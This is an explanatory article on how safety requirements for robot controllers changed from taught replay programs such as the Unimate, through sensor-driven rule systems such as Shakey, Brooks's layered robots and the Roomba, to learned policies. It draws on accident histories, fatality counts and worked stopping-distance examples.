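# Safety requirements for learned robot controllers, and the move from taught instructions to sensor-driven behaviour

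## What a robot controller does and what a safety requirement says about it

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine, most often a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools. Its controller turns a program, sensor readings or both into motor commands. The industrial robots of the 1960s replayed movements that a person had taught them. Engineers later wrote rules that made the next movement depend on sensor readings. Many robots now run learned policies, which are functions from observations to actions whose parameters come from training rather than from a programmer.

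People who share a room with a robot need some assurance about how it will move, whichever kind of controller it has. A safety requirement provides this by stating, in a form that can be checked, what the robot must never do, or may do only below a stated rate, whatever its task. Each change in controllers made the robot's path harder to predict, which changed what a requirement had to cover and how people could check it.

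### Sense, compute, move

OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, lists the parts of a controller in its *Technical Manual*: a power source, sensors, a computer that receives their signals, programming functions, and command signals that run back to the arm and its gripper. These parts form a loop that repeats many times a second. The sensors take a measurement, the computer calculates a command, the motors move the arm, and the arm's new position changes the next measurement.

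Control engineers call the loop closed when the measured result feeds into the next command, and open when it does not. Bernhardsson (2020), in *Introduction to Control*, describes open-loop control as making a plan and executing it, and closed-loop control as comparing the actual result with the desired one and acting on the difference. In the lecture's example, a car with a fixed throttle slows down on a hill, while cruise control with feedback opens the throttle when the speed drops.

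A robot can be closed-loop in one respect and open-loop in another. Sensors in an arm's joints let the controller correct each joint until it reaches the commanded angle. If no sensor measures where people are, the arm is still open-loop with respect to them and will move accurately to its programmed point whether or not a person is there.

### One cup, three controllers

Take a robot arm that passes a cup of hot tea across a table to a seated person.

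In the taught version, a programmer uses a portable control device called a teach pendant to move the arm through the handover once, and the controller stores a series of positions along the way. The controller then replays these positions in order and opens the gripper at the last one. If the person has moved to the left, the arm still delivers the tea to their original position.

An engineer who wants the arm to adapt can instead write rules that tell it to move towards a point just in front of the open palm in the camera image, slow to 0.25 metres per second once the palm is nearer than 60 centimetres, and open the gripper when the wrist sensor measures a steady pull. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that compared these two designs. An arm handed each participant a cup four times in a row, either at a fixed transfer point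 or at one that the controller updated from camera and proximity readings of the hand. The release rule is the delicate one because its timing matters. *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (2026) points out that the cup may drop if the gripper opens too early, and that the person has to tug at it if the gripper opens too late.

The third controller is a learned policy. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, recorded 1,000 handovers between people and used them to train a model that generates the arm's motion from the receiver's movements. In their user studies, handovers that followed a moving receiver took less time and felt more comfortable than handovers designed for a stationary receiver. Such training produces a mapping from situations to actions "rather than a recording of one sequence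 of movements" (*Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, 2026), and no one could point to a part of that mapping that corresponds to any of the engineer's three rules.

### Hazard, risk and safety function

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery, a hazard is a potential source of injury or damage to health. The hot tea and the moving gripper are both hazards. A risk combines the probability of an injury with its degree. The risk of scalding is lower if the cup has a lid, which makes spills less likely, or if the tea is cooler, which would make a burn milder.

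Under the same regulation, a safety function is a function that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. One example is a factory robot's arm being stopped by a switch on the fence gate when someone opens the gate. Another is the tea-carrying arm slowing down near a hand. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance to the standard for safety-related machine controls, sets out what designers must specify for each safety function. This includes the triggering event, the reaction, the permitted time between the two, the required reliability, the behaviour when power fails and the conditions for a restart. For the tea-carrying arm, the trigger could be a hand nearer than 60 centimetres, the reaction slowing from a top speed of 1 metre per second to 0.25, and the permitted time 0.4 seconds.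 If the power fails, the gripper should keep hold of the tea.

The required reliability depends on whether the injury can heal, how often and for how long someone is in the danger zone, and whether that person could still get out of the way, as the insurers' institute for occupational safety explains (IFA, 2017).

A safety requirement, unlike a safety function, describes an outcome without specifying how to achieve it. For example, a requirement might be that the gripper never moves faster than 0.25 metres per second within 30 centimetres of a hand. Slowing the gripper when it is 60 centimetres from a hand is one way to meet that requirement.

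### Goals, objectives and requirements

The safety requirement also differs from the task goal, which is to hand the person the tea soon and without spilling it. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) expresses the task as a cost function and safety as a set of constraints. A brisk handover may score very well on the cost function and still break a constraint. If the designer instead adds a penalty for speed near hands to the cost function, a large enough saving in time can outweigh the penalty. The paper ranks such penalties as the weakest of three levels of safety, at which the designer only encourages the robot to respect the limit.

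Learned policies add a third quantity, the training objective, which is the number that the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce (or increase). For a policy that copies demonstrations, it could be the average difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that an average of this kind favours common cases at the expense of rare ones. Suppose a child reaches for the cup in one demonstration out of every thousand. A policy that handles all of those wrongly and everything else correctly has an error rate of only 0.1 percent, but that low rate is no evidence that the arm is safe around children.

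### "Never" and "at most p per hour"

Engineers state safety requirements in two main forms. The stricter form requires that the robot never enters a set $F$ of harmful states. A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, and here it contains the positions and speeds of the arm, the cup and the hand. For the tea, $F$ contains every state in which the gripper is within 30 centimetres of a hand and moving faster than 0.25 metres per second.

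Staying out of $F$ takes more than checking whether the present state lies in it. Imagine the gripper 40 centimetres from a hand and heading straight for it at 1 metre per second, with brakes that can take off 2.5 metres per second every second. Slowing to 0.25 requires about 19 centimetres, and only 10 remain before the boundary. The state is not yet harmful, but harm is already unavoidable. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the standard calculation for finding such states:

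$$V(s)=\min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is a safety margin that is negative exactly when $s$ lies in $F$, and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows if the robot takes action $a$. $V(s)$ is the worst margin the robot will meet from $s$ onwards, even if it always takes the best action. If $V(s)$ is negative, the robot will end up in $F$ whatever it does. This is why the slow-down has to begin at 60 centimetres. A delay of a tenth of a second uses 10 of the 30 centimetres available, and braking uses another 19.

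The calculation assumes a hand at rest. If the person lunges for the cup, the gap closes faster and the arm may enter $F$ even if its brakes work perfectly. "Never" therefore applies only while the assumptions about brakes, sensors and people hold.

The other form of requirement is that the chance of entering $F$ is at most $p$ per hour under stated operating conditions. These are the places, people, objects and tasks the claim covers, such as one seated adult, a clear table and ordinary indoor light. A value of $p$ measured under those conditions does not apply to a kitchen with toddlers in it. The unit of time also matters. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues define their probabilistic level for each time step. A controller that issues ten commands a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so a limit that holds with 99.99 percent probability at each step still allows an average of 3.6 violating steps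 an hour.

Machine builders already use an hourly rate for safety functions, which DGUV gives as the "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour". This rate measures how often the function itself breaks down, not how often the robot enters $F$. If a designer set the slow-down to trigger at 30 centimetres instead of 60, the arm would repeatedly enter $F$ during handovers even though the function worked exactly as specified.

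### Checking the same requirement on each controller

The speed requirement applies with the same wording to all three versions of the arm. The versions differ in how predictable their movements are, and so in how the requirement can be checked.

An engineer can list the taught arm's whole path in advance and look up the speed at every point. OSHA calls a robot's movements predictable if the workpiece and the environment stay constant, but cautions that complex programs contain movements so infrequent that workers may not expect them. But whether a position is harmful depends on where the person's hand is, and the program contains no information about that. This is one reason factories put such robots behind fences.

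The arm with sensor rules takes a different path for every person and every table, so nobody could list all its paths, but an engineer can read the rule. If the code caps the speed at 0.25 metres per second whenever the measured distance to a hand is under 60 centimetres, a single argument covers every path the arm could take, provided the hand is at rest. That argument depends on the measurement being correct. If the vision software mistakes a gloved hand for a napkin, the gripper will reach the hand at full speed even though the code runs correctly.

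The learned policy's paths also vary, and it has no written rule to inspect. The National Academies' report observes that a learned component is specified by its training examples, which can never cover every combination of inputs, so verification has to rely on testing. Tests cover only a sample of situations, and two properties of learned policies make the sampling harder. Some policies model a distribution over actions, so the same scene can lead to different movements on different runs. Small errors also accumulate until the robot reaches states unlike those in its training data, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats as the main limitation of learning by copying an expert. For example, a grip one centimetre too low changes the next camera image, the policy responds slightly worse to that unfamiliar image, and the errors build as the movement continues. Testing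 single actions against recorded images would miss this, so testers have to run the whole control loop.

Since the requirement concerns only distance and speed, an engineer can work around the missing rule without reading the policy, by placing the hand-written speed cap between the policy and the motors as a safety filter that checks each proposed action. The safety argument can then be checked by reading the code again, though it still depends on the sensors. The filter also keeps the safety function in conventional code, where the machine-control standard applies most directly; DGUV notes that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. This approach works only if someone can write $F$ down.

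### Physical limits and semantic hazards

$F$ is easy to write down for the gripper's speed near a hand, because the requirement is a physical limit, meaning one stated in measurable quantities such as distance, speed, force or space.

Now put an open laptop on the table. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, use this case: an arm should not carry a cup of water over a laptop, though it may carry a dry sponge along the same route. Neither journey need involve a collision or excessive speed. The danger depends on what the objects are, which makes it a semantic hazard. (Water on a laptop damages property, so strictly it falls outside the EU's definition of a hazard. Hot tea carried over a child's arm has the same structure and falls inside it.)

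A semantic hazard can still be written as a set $F$ once someone has named it. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues told a language model which object was in the gripper and which objects were in the scene. For the cup and the laptop, the model produced three constraints: stay out of the space above the laptop, approach it with caution, and limit the cup's rotation. Their software turned the first constraint into a geometric region that the gripper may not enter. The calculation is then no harder than for a speed limit. The hard part is naming every such hazard beforehand, which Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, consider infeasible for robots that do open-ended work in homes.

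Some harmful states are hard to define geometrically even after someone has named them. A spill, for example, is obvious in a photograph but very awkward to express as a distance between objects. Nakamura and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on images labelled safe or unsafe and used its output to define $F$. This makes a requirement against spilling usable, but the boundary of the harmful set is now learned, like the policy, and an inspector cannot read either.

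Sinha and colleagues see physical and semantic safety as a spectrum. Cases differ in how much the judgement depends on context and in how long the harm takes to follow. A gripper moving too fast injures someone at once. A cup of tea that the arm has set down gently at the edge of the table, within a toddler's reach, may scald the child ten minutes later, even though the arm is now still and stayed within every speed and distance limit.

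## The Unimate: taught movements behind a fence

General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in 1961, at a plant near Trenton, New Jersey. The robot was a Unimate, made by Unimation, and it unloaded a die-casting press, which forms parts from molten metal, according to The Henry Ford's *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. The arm weighed 4,000 pounds (about 1.8 tonnes), according to Assembly Magazine. The Unimate had no external sensors, so its controller could not detect a person in its way.

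### Recording and replaying a movement

To teach the arm, a worker drove it to a position with selector switches and pressed a button to save the point, as Peterson (2023), in *Origin Story*, describes. The worker then drove it to the next point and did the same again. Lozano-Perez (1983), in *Robot Programming*, a survey of the field, sets out what such a program contains: a sequence of joint positions, plus signals to other equipment. In symbols, it is

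$$(q^1,u^1),\ (q^2,u^2),\ \dots,\ (q^m,u^m)$$

where $q^k$ lists the position of every joint at step $k$ and $u^k$ is a signal such as "close the gripper".

Accounts differ on how the Unimate stored this list. History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot* describes a rotating drum with parity checks, which detect when a stored digit has flipped. An undetected error could send the arm to a position nobody had taught. A developer's account, reposted in *story of robotics innovation* (2010), instead describes a solid-state memory that kept its contents without power.

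According to the same developer, the replay used the kind of joint feedback explained earlier, with encoders on the shafts to measure position and hydraulic valves to move the joints. Once the arm reached one position in the list, the controller moved on to the next.

The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for occupational safety, describes a full program of this kind on a Unimate at a die-casting company in 1984. The arm took a casting out of the press, dipped it into a cooling tank and put it into a machine that trimmed the edges. The 27-step cycle lasted about a minute.

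Replay works only if every part is where it was during teaching. Lozano-Perez points out that factories achieved this by engineering the surroundings, for example with feeders that put each part in a known position.

### From the teach pendant to programming languages

Later robots came with a teach pendant, a hand-held control device. The instructor uses it to move the arm in small increments and records only a few positions, and the controller fills in the path between them. Depending on the system, the controller moves each joint independently, follows a straight line in joint coordinates, or moves the gripper in a straight line through the room. These methods can produce different paths between the same two points, so the arm may pass through places where the instructor never put it. For spray painting, where the whole path matters, the instructor leads the arm through the complete motion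 and the controller records closely spaced points.

Lozano-Perez calls all of these methods "guiding". Their weakness is that the instructor demonstrates a single sequence, without loops, conditions or calculations. Some manufacturers added simple branches and searches, such as lowering the gripper until it touches the top of a part.

In robot-level programming, an engineer writes a computer program that specifies motions and sensor readings. The first such language, MHI, dates from 1960–61, the same time as the Unimate. It controlled a robot hand with touch sensors at MIT, and its basic instruction was to move until a sensor detected a given condition. Stanford's WAVE followed in 1970, and Unimation began developing its own language, VAL, in 1975. Unimation's *User's Guide to VAL* (1978) presents it as a system for programming computer-controlled robots in general. In a sample VAL program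 in the survey, the gripper closes on a peg. If the fingers close too far, the peg is missing, so the robot opens them, moves down and tries again. After a set number of failures, it stops and prints a message.

Task-level programming would let the user state only the result, such as "insert peg in hole", and leave software to work out the motions from geometric models of the robot and the parts. In 1983 this was still being researched, and guiding was the most widely used method.

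### Deriving the fence

The list of taught positions, together with the rule for filling in the path between them, determines everywhere the arm should go. Let $B(q)$ be the region of space that the arm, its gripper and the part it carries fill when the joints are at $q$. The union of these regions over one cycle is the swept region $P$. The arm cannot hit anyone who stays out of $P$, provided that it runs this program and runs it correctly.

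That proviso is a lot to rely on. Someone may re-teach a point or load a different program, or a valve may stick. The engineer therefore replaces $P$ with everything the arm could reach under any program at all:

$$W=\bigcup_{q\in Q}B(q)$$

Here $Q$ contains every joint position that the mechanical stops allow. $W$ depends on the arm's size and where the stops are, and no program can move the arm outside $W$ as long as the stops hold. $W$ includes the space behind the robot, because the rear of the machine swings round when the front does.

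The harmful set $F$ now contains every state in which any part of a person is inside $W$ while the motors have power. A fence around $W$ keeps people out during normal work. When someone has to go in, the gate switch from the earlier example, called an interlock, cuts the power.

The arm takes time to stop after the gate opens, so the gate must stand some distance outside $W$. If stopping takes half a second and a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, they cover 80 centimetres in that time, and the gate must be at least that far from $W$. Closing the gate must not restart the arm, since the person may still be inside. Power should return only when someone outside, with a view of the whole enclosure, presses a separate button.

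Nothing in the argument depends on what the program does. It holds for a program full of mistakes, and it would hold just as well for a learned policy. People have to trust the fence, the switch, the stopping time and the restart procedure instead, and an inspector can check most of that with a tape measure and a stopwatch. (The fence must also be strong enough to stop a part that flies out of the gripper, which $W$ does not cover.)

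Teaching is an exception, because the instructor often has to stand inside $W$ with the power on. NIOSH advised running the robot at a slow, safe speed during this work, but Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) noted in *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee* that no experiment had yet determined what speed was safe.

### Williams, Urada and the die-cast operator

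Popular histories name Robert Williams, a Ford worker in Michigan, as the first person killed by a robot. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he died on 26 January 1979, after entering the third level of an automated storage area to investigate a malfunction. A transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him, so the machine that killed him was not a fixed arm like the Unimate. Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* gives a different account, in which a robot's arm hit him in the head while he was retrieving a part from a storage bin.

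A jury awarded Williams's estate $10 million against Litton, which had built the system, and Litton later settled for less. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), Litton said Ford had promised to keep employees out of the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. Litton alleged that the lock-out system was off when Williams went in. Neither appeal decided whether that was true, because both concerned only whether Litton could recover its money from Ford.

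Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, died in 1981 while trying to fix a robot. The plant had a safety fence designed to disconnect the robot's power, according to *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written in Blood*. Sanderson and colleagues summarise a Japanese case that appears to be his, though they don't name him: a repairman climbed over a safety fence while the robot was operational, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. If this was Urada, the fence did not cut the power because its switch responds to the gate, which stayed shut when he climbed over.

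Two of the other Japanese deaths in the same summary involved restarts. One worker switched a robot back on before getting clear of it. Another was still within reach of a welding robot when a colleague started it.

The 1984 death at the die-casting company, which involved the Unimate with the 27-step program, has the fullest official account. An operator with 15 years' experience went inside the safety rail while the robot was running, perhaps to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air hose. The rear of the robot pinned him against a steel post, and he died five days later. Sanderson and colleagues called this the first publicly documented robot-related death in the United States, evidently unaware of the Williams case.

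NIOSH concluded that the major factor may have been the operator's own behaviour, since a training course had warned him against going in only weeks before. That seems too hard on him. The gate had an interlock, but anyone could walk in without touching the switch, because there was a 32-inch (81-centimetre) gap between the gate and the casting machine and a 19-inch gap at the other end of the rail. The enclosure did not meet the requirement, and measuring the gaps would have shown this. The company later closed them with a fence.

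He must have known the robot's routine well, having worked beside it. But people watch the gripper, and the rear of the robot caught him. Neither he nor the management had noticed that someone could be trapped between the rear and the post. The post was there to restrain the arm if it went out of control, but the arm was following its taught path. When his body blocked it, the robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, because the joint had not reached its commanded position. His co-workers could not free him with the robot's own teach pendant, and the director of manufacturing finally did so with one from another robot.

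### Counting the deaths

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) provides the main US count. Layne searched the written descriptions in the national census of fatal workplace injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. This left 41 deaths in 26 years. The categories below overlap.

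| Circumstance | Deaths (of 41) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary robot | 34 | 83% |
| Robot struck the person while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
| Manufacturing industry | 32 | 78% |
| Maintenance on the robot under way | 24 | 59% |

The share for maintenance is a minimum, since some descriptions were too brief to tell whether maintenance was involved. Maintenance appears in 42 percent of the cases up to 2004 and in 73 percent of the later ones, and Layne suggests that fuller descriptions may explain part of the rise. The total is probably too low as well, because the search would have missed any description that didn't use its search terms. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, which is 20 more than Layne's in a shorter period. Layne does not discuss the discrepancy, but notes that there is no agreed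 definition of a robot. With so few deaths, the choice of definition can noticeably change the count.

Carr (2023), in *Robotics research in other industries*, presents Layne's figures under the heading "Traditional robots have a good safety record". The figures average fewer than two deaths a year, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,070 US workplace deaths from all causes in 2024. But few workers go near a robot, and Layne's study does not report how many did or for how long, so the risk per hour of exposure cannot be calculated from it. Yearly deaths stayed roughly level while worldwide robot installations rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 a year. This suggests that the risk per robot fell, though the installation figures are not specific to the United States.

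Newer data cover injuries as well as deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* identifies 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers filed with OSHA from 2015 to 2022, 54 of them involving stationary robots. Because of finger amputations, the study recommends guards that can detect individual hands and limbs. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that the most common cause of accidents in Japan was people entering the robot's working area for maintenance and inspection.

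### How predictable a taught robot is

Hand-coded robots deserve their reputation for predictability as far as their paths are concerned. The accidents mostly resulted from uncertainty about when the robot would move and whether anyone would be in its way.

It is uncertain when a robot will move, because one that is standing still may only be waiting. Lozano-Perez notes that most programming systems let the robot wait for an on/off signal before its next step, such as starting to grasp when a new part interrupts a light beam. A waiting robot can look the same as one without power, and a hand clearing a jam can interrupt the beam just as a part would. Layne cites a roughly similar death, in which someone unintentionally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the worker. Of the 17 maintenance deaths whose descriptions specify the work, 12 involved unjamming, cleaning a sensor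 or troubleshooting.

OSHA's caution about movements too rare for workers to expect applies especially to robot-level programs. According to Lozano-Perez, most statements in many of these programs check for errors and decide how to respond. NIOSH wanted training courses to stress the warning "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped".

Faults cause movements that are not in the program, and people repair a robot when its behaviour is least certain. Whether the robot has power therefore matters more than knowing its path. NIOSH told supervisors to let nobody in unless the robot was on hold, powered down or running at reduced speed. But a robot on hold still has power, so a single signal or button press can restart it. For work outside the normal routine, Layne gives stricter advice, which is to shut the power off completely and lock it off so that nobody can turn it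 back on while someone is inside.

Sanderson and colleagues warned that employees sometimes climb over a fence rather than use the gate. A fence protects people reliably only if they rarely need to go inside, but they repeatedly have to go in to clear jams and clean sensors.

Most robots in use today still do this kind of work. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots at around 5 million and describes most deployed robots as single-purpose machines for repetitive tasks such as spray-painting cars. This description does not show how many replay fixed positions, how many use a camera to adjust them, or how many stand behind a fence. The requirement of the 1980s still works for robots behind a fence, whatever program they run. It cannot serve robots meant to work alongside people, because it forbids them from sharing the same space.

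## Shakey, Genghis and the Roomba: hand-written rules that react to sensors

A robot that drives from room to room cannot work inside a fence. It also cannot rely on a taught program, because its wheels slip and people move the furniture. Decades before learned policies became common, engineers therefore wrote rules that set the robot's next movement based on sensor readings, and those rules alone were enough to make its path hard to predict.

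### Shakey: look, plan, then move

The research institute SRI worked on a wheeled robot called Shakey from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's technical reports. Shakey carried a television camera, an optical range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors. Its computers were too large for it to carry, so they sent commands by radio.

Shakey's software kept a model of the world as a list of statements in formal logic, such as which room a box was in. For one set of experiments, the list began with 170 statements. A planning program called STRIPS looked for a sequence of actions that would make a goal statement true. It described each action by what had to be true beforehand, what the action made false and what it made true. To go through a door, for example, Shakey had to be next to it and the door had to be unblocked. The action deleted the statement that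 Shakey was in the first room and added a statement that it was in the second. The actions themselves were "preprogrammed" (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), so STRIPS only chose which ones to use and in what order. Another program, PLANEX, supervised the plan as Shakey carried it out.

Shakey moved very slowly, and this order of work added to the delay. The control software did not allow a picture or a range reading while Shakey was rolling or turning, so it had to stop to take one. Between readings, only the touch sensors could detect an obstacle. If someone stepped into the path after the last picture, the model would not include them, and Shakey would keep rolling until a whisker touched them.

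A wrong model usually led to a wrong action, though the action often exposed the mistake through a bump or a new picture. The reports work through an example in which Shakey has to push a box in front of a door, and the experimenters put an extra box in its way. The camera finds the path blocked, a vision routine adds the new box to the model, and PLANEX picks a detour through another room. (This is what the team expected to happen, not a record of a run.)

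Some of Shakey's reflexes bypassed the planner. It stopped when a whisker touched something, although a program could switch that reflex off. It also backed away six inches (15 centimetres) if it pushed against something immovable, and no program could override that.

The team also adapted the surroundings to the sensors. They first painted some surfaces of the boxes black, which gave the camera good contrast. But black reflected too little light for the range-finder, so they changed to red.

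A person could read Shakey's plan before the robot moved, much as they could read a taught program. But the plan worked only while Shakey's model of the rooms matched the real ones, and one misplaced box could make the robot go through a different door.

### Brooks's layers

According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), most AI researchers in the mid-1980s still divided a mobile robot's controller into sensing, planning and execution. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected that such a controller cannot run until every part exists, and that changing one part often means changing the parts next to it. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986), he divided the controller by behaviour instead. He built and debugged one complete behaviour, left it unchanged, and added the next on top. He called this a subsumption architecture.

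Layer 0 keeps the robot from hitting things. A ring of twelve sonars measures distances, and one module halts the robot if something is dead ahead. Another module treats every detected object as a force pushing the robot away, and steers accordingly. Layer 1 makes the robot wander by choosing a new heading every ten seconds or so and bending it away from obstacles. Layer 2 looks for open space in the distance and heads for it. All the layers run at once. A higher layer takes control by replacing the messages on one of a lower layer's connections with its own, which is called suppression.

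The newer layer therefore overrides the older one, even though the older one is there to prevent collisions. In Brooks's robot, the wandering layer replaced the command that steered the robot away from obstacles but left the halt command in place. If it had suppressed the halt command too, the collision detector would have kept working but had no effect on the wheels. Anyone checking such a robot has to trace the connections between modules as well as read the modules themselves.

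The robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without a collision. Two people could herd it through doorways by walking towards it. Brooks notes that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly", and that a fast one might still hit the robot. The run was also short. If it lasted five hours, a robot that averaged 0.6 collisions an hour would still have had about a one in twenty chance of completing it without a collision.

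### Genghis: walking from 57 small machines

Brooks's six-legged robot Genghis, which was 35 centimetres long and weighed about a kilogram, shows how far this method could go. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes its controller, which consisted of 57 state machines. A state machine is a small program that is always in one of a few named states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out.

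He added them in eight steps. Two machines per leg hold its two motors at set positions, which makes the robot stand. For walking, each leg gets a machine that lowers it if it is up, one that swings it forward while it is raised, and one that lifts it on command. A single machine for the whole robot adds up how far forward or back all six legs are, and moves them slightly until the sum is zero. So when one leg swings forward, the legs on the ground push back and the body moves forward. Another machine sends the lifting commands, to one leg every 0.4 seconds or to three legs every 1.2 seconds.

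With these 32 machines Genghis could walk, but it pitched and rolled heavily on rough ground. Brooks added machines that reduce the force on a leg when it gets too high. On a test course with a single 5-centimetre obstacle, these cut the standard deviation of the pitch readings from 3.6 to 2.3. He then added machines that respond to steep pitch, which cut it to 1.9. Others lift the legs higher when a leg or whisker hits an obstacle.

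The last two steps let Genghis follow a slowly walking person. The first blocks the lifting commands unless infrared sensors detect movement nearby. The second turns the robot towards the movement by shortening the backward swing of the legs on that side.

No message in Genghis's network refers to a person or to following. Someone who reads all 57 machines can work out how each leg will respond, but to find out where the robot will go, they have to run it or simulate it with its surroundings. The infrared sensors respond to moving warmth, so Genghis would probably follow a dog as well. Later humanoids learned to walk from data, but even with Genghis's hand-written rules, it was hard to predict the robot's route from its program.

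### The case for a central model and against it

Brooks argued against a central model mainly because sensor readings contain errors, often contradict each other, and often can't be converted exactly into the quantities a model needs. A layer that uses a few readings directly doesn't have to settle every contradiction first. Speed was another reason, since the simple layers keep the robot out of trouble when a sophisticated layer above them takes too long to produce an answer. He also held that complex behaviour may come from complex surroundings, and so does not require a complex controller.

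He objected to making everything pass through one model, not to maps or plans themselves. His list of future layers included both.

Defenders of planning replied that some tasks require looking ahead. Fikes and colleagues had already pointed out that tasks people think need little skill can require quite complex planning. Shakey's detour is an example, since a robot that only reacts to the nearest obstacle would find the way through another room by luck, if at all. *AI & Robotics* reports a related but overstated criticism, that subsumption has no memory of actions and so cannot carry out a predetermined sequence. Brooks's state machines can store values, and one of his modules added up the distance travelled, but nothing in the first three layers could hold a plan like Shakey's.

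Each design had an advantage for people nearby. Shakey's plan showed its intended route in advance, while Brooks's robot moved away from someone who approached it. The two designs can be combined, and Shakey's reflexes were already a small step in that direction.

### A robot vacuum and a staircase

Robot vacuums brought prioritised rules into ordinary homes. Jones and Mass, in *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*, a patent belonging to the Roomba's maker iRobot, describe a cleaner whose processor has 256 bytes of working memory. Several behaviours run in parallel, and a priority scheme picks the one that controls the wheels. A simplified version has four rules:

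| Priority | Condition | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cliff sensor detects no floor | Rotate away until the sensors detect floor again |
| 2 | The bumper touches something | Turn to a random new heading away from it |
| 3 | Wall-following is switched on | Keep the wall close on the right |
| 4 | None of these | Drive straight ahead at 0.306 metres per second |

The robot starts following a wall after a random number of bumps and stops after a random distance. The random numbers come from the fastest-changing digits of a timer, so two runs from the same spot in the same room will usually differ, and even someone who has the whole program can't predict where the robot will be in ten minutes.

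They can still say something about the stairs. Let the safety requirement be that the robot never drives over a drop of 90 millimetres or more, which is the minimum height that iRobot counts as a cliff. As with the tea-carrying arm, the robot needs room to react and brake, which here is the distance $d$ between the patch of floor the sensor checks and the wheels:

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}<d$$

Suppose $d$ is 10 centimetres, the reaction time $t$ is 0.1 seconds, and the braking deceleration $a$ is 1 metre per second squared. At a speed $v$ of 0.306 metres per second, the robot stops with about 2 centimetres to spare. This holds for any forward path up to the edge, whatever the random numbers were.

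The argument also holds only if the cliff rule has top priority. Jones and Mass include "panic" turns for a robot that is stuck, and these could swing the robot over the edge if they outranked the cliff rule. Jones and Mass therefore give the cliff response "immediate precedence over all other behaviors". Engineers who put a safety filter over a learned policy rely on the same kind of priority.

### Dark carpets and undetected drops

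The cliff sensor does not measure depth. As the patent *Robot obstacle detection system* explains, it shines infrared light at the floor and measures how much comes back. The emitter and detector are angled so that the lit patch and the patch in view overlap fully only at the expected floor height. If the floor is lower, the overlap shrinks and less light returns. In simplified form, the robot turns away when

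$$\rho\left(1-\frac{h}{H}\right)<\tau$$

where $\rho$ is the floor's reflectivity, $h$ is how far the floor lies below its normal level, $H$ is the depth at which the overlap disappears, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The designers set $\tau$ so that the sensor still detects the darkest available floor material at normal height. On a floor that reflects eight times as much light, the alarm comes only when $h$ reaches seven-eighths of $H$, a slight delay.

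A single reading cannot separate $\rho$ from $h$, so a floor darker than the designers allowed for gives the same signal as a missing floor. Black paint caused a similar failure in Shakey's range-finder. iRobot warns that a Roomba may back away or spin on a dark surface and then report an error. eufy's *Why Is RoboVac Not Suitable for Black Flooring or Carpet?* describes such floors as unsuitable for its robot.

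The robot mistakes a dark carpet for a drop and stays off it, so it fails at cleaning but still meets the safety requirement. Roborock's *Why does robot cleanner refuse to clean the dark carpet?* says that customers cannot disable the sensors, because most homes need them. An owner who tapes something pale over the sensors may get the carpet cleaned, but the robot will then drive down the stairs. Factory workers similarly bypassed an inconvenient safeguard when they climbed over a fence to clear a jam.

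Missing a real drop is worse. The patented robot's four cliff sensors check only four patches of floor, so a narrow hole could pass between them and catch a wheel. A wheel-drop sensor would detect this, but only after the wheel had lost its support.

Cliff detection also depends on the direction of travel. The Roomba 500 has an interface that lets an owner's program drive it, with a "Safe" mode that keeps some protections. In that mode, iRobot specifies cliff detection for moving forward, but for moving backward only in a tight turn. A program that reverses the robot straight towards a staircase could therefore send it over the edge. The stopping calculation does not help here, because it only works if the sensor passes over the edge before the wheels do.

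### Writing the assumptions into the requirement

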